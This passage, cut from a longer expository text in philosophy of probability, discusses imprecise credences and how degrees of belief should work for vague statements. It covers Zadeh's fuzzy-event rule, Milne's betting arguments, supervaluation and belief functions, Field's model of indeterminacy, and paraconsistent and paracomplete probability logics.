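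Critics also point out that a range from 0.3 to 0.7 replaces one arbitrary number with two. Supporters concede that the ends of the range are vague, but regard a rough range as less arbitrary than a single value. Another proposal is to weight each probability in the set and take the average, which restores a precise credence. This requires evidence for the weights, and someone who can't choose between the probabilities may have no better basis for weighting them.

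Much of the current dispute is about how to act. A permissive rule known as maximality excludes an option only if some other option has a higher average payoff under every probability in the set. With Ellsberg's urn, betting on black has a higher average payoff than betting on red if there are more than 30 black balls and a lower one if there are fewer, so the rule allows either bet. It also allows either of the other two bets, so it permits both the common choices and their opposites. The caution in Schmeidler's theory is an additional rule.

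The difference is largest for people who judge actions by their effects in the distant future. A policy may do more good than harm under some probabilities in a person's set and more harm than good under others. Someone with a precise credence can still rank the policy against doing nothing, but someone with indeterminate credences has to choose on other grounds, such as a duty to deal with a present harm. Critics infer from the choice that the person has a best guess after all, but a choice made because of that duty isn't evidence of how likely the person thinks the distant effects are.

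A set of probabilities wide enough to express complete ignorance also prevents learning. Suppose many envelopes come from one source with an unknown share of red chips, and a person's set contains every probability distribution over that share. One of these distributions assigns probability 1 to a share of one in a thousand. Even after 100 red chips in a row, the next chip has only a 0.1% chance of being red under that distribution, while under others the chance is nearly 100%. To learn from the chips, the person has to exclude distributions like this one from the start, but complete ignorance gives no more reason to exclude them than to split the probability equally between the colours.

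## Degrees of belief in vague statements

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to seal a clearly red chip or a borderline one, red to degree 0.4, in an envelope. We don't know which chip is inside, and even after we open the envelope, "is it red?" may have no plain answer. Our credence in "the chip is red" therefore has to reflect both our uncertainty about the toss and the vagueness of "red".

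### Zadeh's rule for fuzzy events

In *Probability Measures of Fuzzy Events* (1968), Zadeh proposed that the probability of a fuzzy event is its expected degree of truth. We multiply each degree the statement might have by the probability of that degree, and add the results. With the maximum for "or" and the minimum for "and", the envelope gives these values:

| Statement | Degree for the clearly red chip | Degree for the borderline chip | Probability |
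|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "Not red" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "Red or not red" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "Red and not red" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Inclusion-exclusion still holds, since 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.7 + 0.3. It holds for each chip, so it also holds for the average. Excluded middle fails because "red or not red" gets only 0.8, and the missing 0.2 comes entirely from the borderline chip. Łukasiewicz's strong "or" would raise the 0.8 to 1.

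A probability of 0.7 for "red" can come from different situations. If the envelope holds a clearly red chip with probability 0.7 and a clearly orange one otherwise, "red or not red" has probability 1. If it certainly holds a chip that is red to degree 0.7, "red or not red" has probability 0.7. The coin-toss envelope lies between the two. So the expected degree of a compound statement doesn't depend only on the expected degrees of its parts, even under Zadeh's truth-functional rules for degrees.

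In *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, Milne points out that the rule is "entirely classical". "The chip is red to a degree of at most 0.4" is a sharp event with an ordinary probability, and the probability of "red" is an ordinary average of degrees of truth. One could still doubt that a credence in "red" should equal this average, so Milne gives a betting argument for it.

### Milne's bets

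In Milne's scheme, a ticket pays more the truer its statement is. A £1 ticket on "red" pays £1 for the clearly red chip and 40p for the borderline one.

Suppose Anna has credence 0.5 in each chip but would buy or sell the ticket on "red" for 80p. A bookmaker sells her that ticket and buys two others from her. One pays £1 if the envelope holds the clearly red chip, and she sells it for 50p. The other pays 40p if the envelope holds the borderline chip, and she sells it for 20p. She has spent 10p more than she received. Whichever chip is in the envelope, she collects as much as she pays out, £1 if it is clearly red and 40p if it is borderline, so she loses 10p either way. At any price below 70p, the bookmaker can reverse the trades, so 70p is the only price that protects her from a sure loss.

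Milne generalises this to Łukasiewicz's logics with any finite number of truth values. A statement such as "'red' has degree 0.4" is either fully true or fully false, so the classical betting argument applies to it. The prices of these sharp statements then determine the price of the vague one. For infinitely many degrees, Milne sketches a similar argument using tickets on ranges of degrees. Narrower ranges put tighter bounds on the price of "red".

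The argument for inclusion-exclusion is especially neat. Suppose A has degree *x*, B has degree *y* and "A and B" has degree *z*, so that "A or B" has degree *x* + *y* − *z*. The gain or loss from any set of bets on these four statements is then an average of what the bets would yield in four ordinary cases:

- both A and B are true (weight *z*),
- only A is true (weight *x* − *z*),
- only B is true (weight *y* − *z*),
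- neither is true (weight 1 − *x* − *y* + *z*).

The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so bets that lose money in all four ordinary cases also lose money at every intermediate degree. The classical proof therefore still applies.

Paris, a Manchester mathematician, had already found axioms that describe exactly the expected degrees of truth in Łukasiewicz's finite logics. In 2006, Daniele Mundici extended the result to the logic with infinitely many truth values.

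All these arguments depend on a rule for paying out on partly true statements. If tickets paid the square of the degree of truth, a ticket on "red" would pay 16p for the borderline chip, and the safe price for "red" would be 58p. Milne considers such payments distorted, because someone who knew that the chip was red to degree 0.4 would have to price "red" at 16p. This is a good reason to prefer the simple rule if someone who knows that the degree is 0.4 should have a credence of 0.4, but not everyone accepts that they should.

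### Learning that the chip is red

Zadeh also gave a rule for conditional probability. Suppose a reliable friend looks inside the envelope and reports that the chip is red. We multiply the probability of each chip by the degree to which the report is true of it, which gives 0.5 and 0.2, and divide both by their total, 0.7. The clearly red chip now has probability 5/7 and the borderline one 2/7, so "red" has probability 5/7 + 2/7 × 0.4, or about 0.83.

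The probability of "red" given "red" is therefore less than 1. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, calls this kind of result surprising, but the obvious alternative, dividing the probability of "A and B" by that of B and using the minimum for "and", gives a worse one. If a chip is known to be red to degree 0.5, then "red" and "red and not red" both have probability 0.5. The probability of "red and not red" given "red" would then be 1, although "red and not red" can never be more than half true of any chip. Milne shows that, of the possible rules for "and", only the product avoids such results. Milne's argument uses conditional bets that the bookmaker gradually calls off as the condition becomes less true.

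### Weighted averages of truth values

Zadeh's rule is a special case of a more general result. To state it, we consider someone who knows all the facts, including the exact shade of the chip and how people use the word "red". For each possible state of the world, we write down the credence this person should have in every statement. This credence is 1 or 0 for precise statements, but for vague ones it depends on which theory of vagueness is right.

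A person with less knowledge can give the possible states weights that sum to 1 and use them to average the fully informed credences. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) shows that people avoid a sure loss exactly when their credences are such weighted averages, provided that tickets pay out the fully informed values. *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (Williams, 2012) extends Joyce's accuracy argument in the same way, showing that if credences are not such an average, some other credences are closer to the fully informed ones in every possible state.

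In the earlier diagram of credences in a statement A and its negation, the safe credences lay on the line between the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now suppose that A may be borderline, and that in that case a fully informed person should have credence 0 in both A and "not A". This adds a third corner at (0, 0), and the safe credences fill the triangle formed by the three corners. For any point outside the triangle, the nearest point of the triangle is closer to all three corners than the original point is.

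Credences of 0.4 in "red" and 0.4 in "not red" are now inside the triangle. If a bookmaker buys both tickets from Anna for 80p, she loses 20p if the chip is a clear case, but keeps the 80p if it is borderline, because neither ticket pays. Switching to 0.5 and 0.5 would lower her squared error from 0.52 to 0.50 if the chip is clearly red or clearly not red, but raise it from 0.32 to 0.50 if the chip is borderline. So she is not certain to lose money, or to become more accurate by changing her credences.

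Williams derives a general form of additivity from this. If the fully informed credences in a list of statements sum to one in every possible state, then a person's credences in them must also sum to one. This follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the average of a constant 1 is 1.

This principle covers ordinary partitions, in which exactly one event has the value 1, and some lists of overlapping categories. The earlier membership functions for "low", "medium" and "high" temperature always sum to one, so under Zadeh's rule the credences must too. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 10°C or 21°C, the credences are 0.17 for "low", 0.63 for "medium" and 0.20 for "high". For the visible chip that is red to degree 0.6 and orange to degree 0.7, the credences sum to 1.3. A bookmaker can't exploit this, because tickets on the two colours pay £1.30 in total.

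### What full knowledge warrants in a borderline case

The sure-loss and accuracy arguments therefore can't tell us what to believe about a known borderline case. They take the fully informed credences as given and work out what everyone else should believe. Williams compares several proposals:

| Theory | A | Not A | A or not A | A and not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene's logic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
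| Logic of paradox | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric logic | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Supervaluation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three theories have the same truth tables, with a third status between true and false. If A has this status, so do "not A", "A or not A" and "A and not A". The theories differ only in how a fully informed person should interpret this status. In Kleene's logic, it means "neither true nor false", and the statement deserves no more belief than a false one. In the philosopher Graham Priest's logic of paradox, it means "both true and false", and the statement deserves full belief. In symmetric logic, it means "half true".

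Credences in "red" and "not red" may sum to less than one in Kleene's logic because "red or not red" need not be true. They may sum to more than one in the logic of paradox because both statements can be true together. In symmetric logic they always sum to one, although the two statements are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Inclusion-exclusion holds in all three logics. Under supervaluation, the two statements are exclusive and exhaustive, but both can have credence 0 while "red or not red" has credence 1, so additivity fails.

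Other theories of vagueness yield ordinary probabilities. Under epistemicism, a fully informed person would know on which side of the sharp boundary the chip lies, so their degree of belief could only be 1 or 0. Edgington's verities can lie between 0 and 1, but they obey the axioms of probability, and so does any weighted average of them.

Some philosophers deny that there is a right credence to average. Williams cites Tim Maudlin, who uses Kleene's truth tables for paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is not true" but holds that the middle status gives no guidance about what to believe. If the same holds for borderline cases, the averaging argument cannot be made.

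### Why supervaluation leads to belief functions

Suppose that, under supervaluation, a fully informed person has credence 1 in statements that are true on every acceptable reading and 0 in all others. Each possible state of the world has a set of acceptable readings. If we treat the state's weight as a mass on that set, a person's credence in A is the total mass of the sets in which every reading makes A true, which is the same sum that defines a belief function.

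A borderline chip is like a smudged label in the earlier box of envelopes, in that it supports "red or not red" without supporting either part. Unlike the smudged label, which hides a definite colour, the chip has no definite colour word. Williams reports Paris's proof, based on work by Shafer and Jaffray, that for a simple language with "not", "and" and "or", the weighted averages of these values are exactly the belief functions.

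### Field's model

The American philosopher Hartry Field reached the same functions by another route. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, starts from an argument of Timothy Williamson's about a man named Joe:

1. Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
2. If Joe is rich, that is a definite fact, and if Joe is not rich, that is a definite fact.
3. So there is a definite fact about whether Joe is rich.

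The same argument would work for any vague statement, so it seems to show that no statement is vague. Field wants to keep excluded middle, and therefore the first premise, and reject the second. But anyone who accepts "Joe is rich or Joe is not rich" has to explain why it is pointless to wonder which is true. Field answers that credences in vague statements obey different rules.

Suppose a person thinks a chip has probability 0.3 of being definitely red, 0.2 of being definitely not red, and 0.5 of being borderline. In Field's model, the person's credence in a statement is the probability that it is definitely true. "Red" therefore gets 0.3 and "not red" gets 0.2, which sum to only 0.5. "Red or not red" is definitely true in all three cases, so it gets credence 1. The missing 0.5 is the probability that the chip is borderline, in which case the question of whether it is red has no definite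 answer. If the person were sure that the chip was not borderline, the credences would be ordinary probabilities.

The model also shows where Williamson's argument goes wrong. If "if" is read as in classical logic, the first premise about the chip has credence 1. The second premise is definitely true only if the chip is a clear case, so it has credence 0.5, and so does the conclusion. The argument is valid, but someone who suspects that the chip is borderline should not be confident of the second premise.

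Field still has to explain "definitely". It would be circular to call a statement definitely true if all acceptable readings make it true, because an acceptable reading is one that isn't definitely wrong. Field compares the word with "objective chance", which also seems impossible to define without circularity. We understand talk of chance through its connection with credences, and we can understand "definitely" in the same way. To treat a question as having no definite answer is to have credences in the two answers that sum to less than one. The probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 are then only a device for calculating these credences.

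In this model, "red" and "definitely red" always have the same credence, here 0.3, although the second is a stronger statement. "Not red" has credence 0.2, but "not definitely red" has credence 0.7 if the boundary of "definitely red" is sharp. If that boundary is vague too, the credences in "definitely red" and "not definitely red" also sum to less than one.

Field applies the idea beyond colour words, with an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Some English speakers lose contact with everyone else before mathematicians invent complex numbers, and later invent them independently. They call the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\", while we call them *i* and −*i*. The two roots have exactly the same mathematical properties, so nothing could settle whether / is the same number as *i*. Field would give credence 0 to both "/ is *i*" and "\\ is *i*", but credence 1 to "one of them is *i*",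 even though the two possibilities are exclusive and exhaustive. Looking for evidence to decide between them would be a mistake.

Ignorance can also produce pairs of numbers that sum to less than one, such as lower probabilities. Field still distinguishes ignorance from vagueness, on the grounds that a precise credence is misguided when a question has no definite answer but only optional when it has one we don't know.

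The model has a drawback that Field doesn't discuss. A person who is sure that two chips are both borderline must give "red" credence 0 for each, even if one is almost clearly red and the other almost clearly orange. Zadeh's rule and verities can distinguish the two chips. Someone who thinks borderline cases come in degrees will therefore find the model too coarse, but someone who thinks it is pointless to speculate about any of them may think this result is correct.

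### What a single credence leaves out

In *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022) object that defenders of these arguments have not justified the betting prices. Truth values alone don't determine the right credence, as the first three rows of the table show. Even when we know what credence each truth value warrants, we may not be able to infer from a single number which bets a person considers fair.

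In symmetric logic, a ticket on a half-true statement pays half the prize, so a bet has three possible outcomes. An ordinary bet has only two, so credences in A and "not A" are enough to calculate its expected value. But if a person's credence in "red" is 1/3 in symmetric logic, we don't know how much of it is credence that "red" is fully true and how much is credence that it is half true, so we have no reason to suppose that they would sell a £1 ticket on "red" for 33p.

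Gil Sanchez and colleagues propose to replace the single number with three: the credences that a statement is fully true, half true and false. The fair price of a £1 ticket is then the first credence plus half the second. The sure-loss argument works again, but it now constrains these prices rather than credences taken as basic. The prices must obey four rules:

- If A implies B, the price of A is at most that of B.
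- The prices of A and "not A" sum to one.
- Inclusion-exclusion holds.
- The price of A equals the price of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B", minus that of "A and not A and B and not B".

The last rule subtracts an overlap that classical logic excludes. For example, if A and B are both half true, every statement in the rule has the value ½, and ½ = ½ + ½ − ½.

Tickets that pay £1 only if a statement is fully true reveal further mistakes. Suppose a person has credence 0.75 that "red" is fully true and 0.25 that it is false, but credence 0.5 that "red or not red" is fully true and 0.5 that it is half true. The person's prices for the two statements are both 75p, and with a suitable price for "not red" they satisfy all four rules. But "red or not red" is fully true whenever "red" is, so it can't be less likely to be fully true. A bookmaker can sell this person a ticket on "'red' is fully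 true" for 75p and buy one on "'red or not red' is fully true" for 50p. The person then loses 25p if "red" is fully true or half true, and £1.25 if it is false.

Bets and accuracy may also conflict. Williams considers a theory in which full knowledge warrants credence ½ in a half-true statement but a ticket on it pays nothing. A credence of ½ in "red and not red" could then be perfectly accurate, yet it would expose the person to a sure loss because the ticket never pays. The betting and accuracy arguments support the same credences only if the payout rule matches the fully informed credence, and that match needs a justification that neither argument provides.

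### Other measures of error

Lindley showed that a fixed formula converts credences scored by other error measures into probabilities. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, extends this result to logics in which full knowledge always warrants a credence of 1 or 0, including Kleene's logic and the logic of paradox. The extension also requires that "A and B" warrant 1 exactly when both A and B do, and that "A or B" warrant 0 exactly when both do.

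Lindley's proof for A and "not A" does not work here. In the logic of paradox, it would have to cover three cases by adjusting only two numbers. Molinari instead considers A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" together. The fully informed credences in these four statements can form only the same four patterns as in classical logic, however many truth values the logic has. If no small change to the four numbers improves the score in every pattern, the converted numbers must satisfy inclusion-exclusion.

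Suppose, for example, that a score uses the fourth power of the error, and that a person who accepts Kleene's logic gives 1/3 to "red" and 1/3 to "not red". Lindley's formula converts each 1/3 into 1/9. The converted numbers must obey inclusion-exclusion, and "red and not red" gets 0, so "red or not red" must convert to 2/9. The person should therefore give "red or not red" about 0.40, which means that the original numbers break inclusion-exclusion.

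Molinari's proof does not cover supervaluation, where "red or not red" can warrant a degree of belief of 1 although neither "red" nor "not red" does. It does not cover fuzzy logic either. Lindley's formula uses only the penalties for true and false statements, and it is unclear how to include a penalty for half-true ones.

### Missing and conflicting evidence

Much recent work on probability without excluded middle concerns evidence rather than vagueness. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) traces part of this work to Brian Weatherson, who used intuitionistic logic and argued that people with little evidence for or against a statement may reasonably have low credences in both the statement and its negation.

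A later theory by Dominik Klein, Ondrej Majer and Soroush Rafiee Rad also allows for conflicting evidence. It divides a probability of 1 among four situations: the evidence only supports a statement A, only opposes it, does both, or does neither. Suppose these have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. A then has probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and its negation has probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The sum is 0.8 because missing evidence lowers it by 0.3 and conflicting evidence raises it by 0.1. Inclusion-exclusion still holds, since the probabilities of "A or not A" (0.7) and "A and not A" (0.1) also sum to 0.8.

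Borja Macías and colleagues extend this theory with an operator that marks information as reliable. For a marked statement, excluded middle and non-contradiction hold again. One of their examples is a mathematical conjecture. We may have no idea whether it is true, but we can be sure that it is either true or false and not both.

In *Paracomplete Probabilities*, Basu and Jain (2026) use a simpler logic with an operator for "undetermined", which they interpret as missing evidence. Excluded middle can fail, but "A, or not A, or A is undetermined" is always true. They prove versions of Bayes's theorem and the law of total probability, which calculates a statement's probability by dividing it into cases.

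In these logics, the value 1 means there is evidence for a statement, not that the statement is true. A gap between A and "not A" therefore doesn't show that the world is indeterminate. For the sealed chip of unknown origin, "red or orange" is certain without evidence for either colour, and a belief function already represents this. Logics without excluded middle are more natural for recording what each source supports than for stating what follows about the chip.

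### Doubts about the logic itself

A person may also be unsure which theory of vagueness is correct. Suppose someone knows that a chip is borderline and is equally inclined to accept Kleene's logic and supervaluation. Their credence in "red or not red" should be 0 if Kleene's logic is correct and 1 if supervaluation is. The natural compromise is 0.5, but that credence is irrational under either theory on its own.

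Williams suggests averaging over all the truth values that the person regards as possible, including those from different theories. The credence of 0.5 is then acceptable. But very few rules apply to everyone, because a person who takes enough theories seriously can justify many combinations of credences. Stronger rules apply again when the person sets some possibilities aside. For example, if the person supposes that the chip is a clear case, only classical truth values remain, and the credences in "red" and "not red" must again sum to one.
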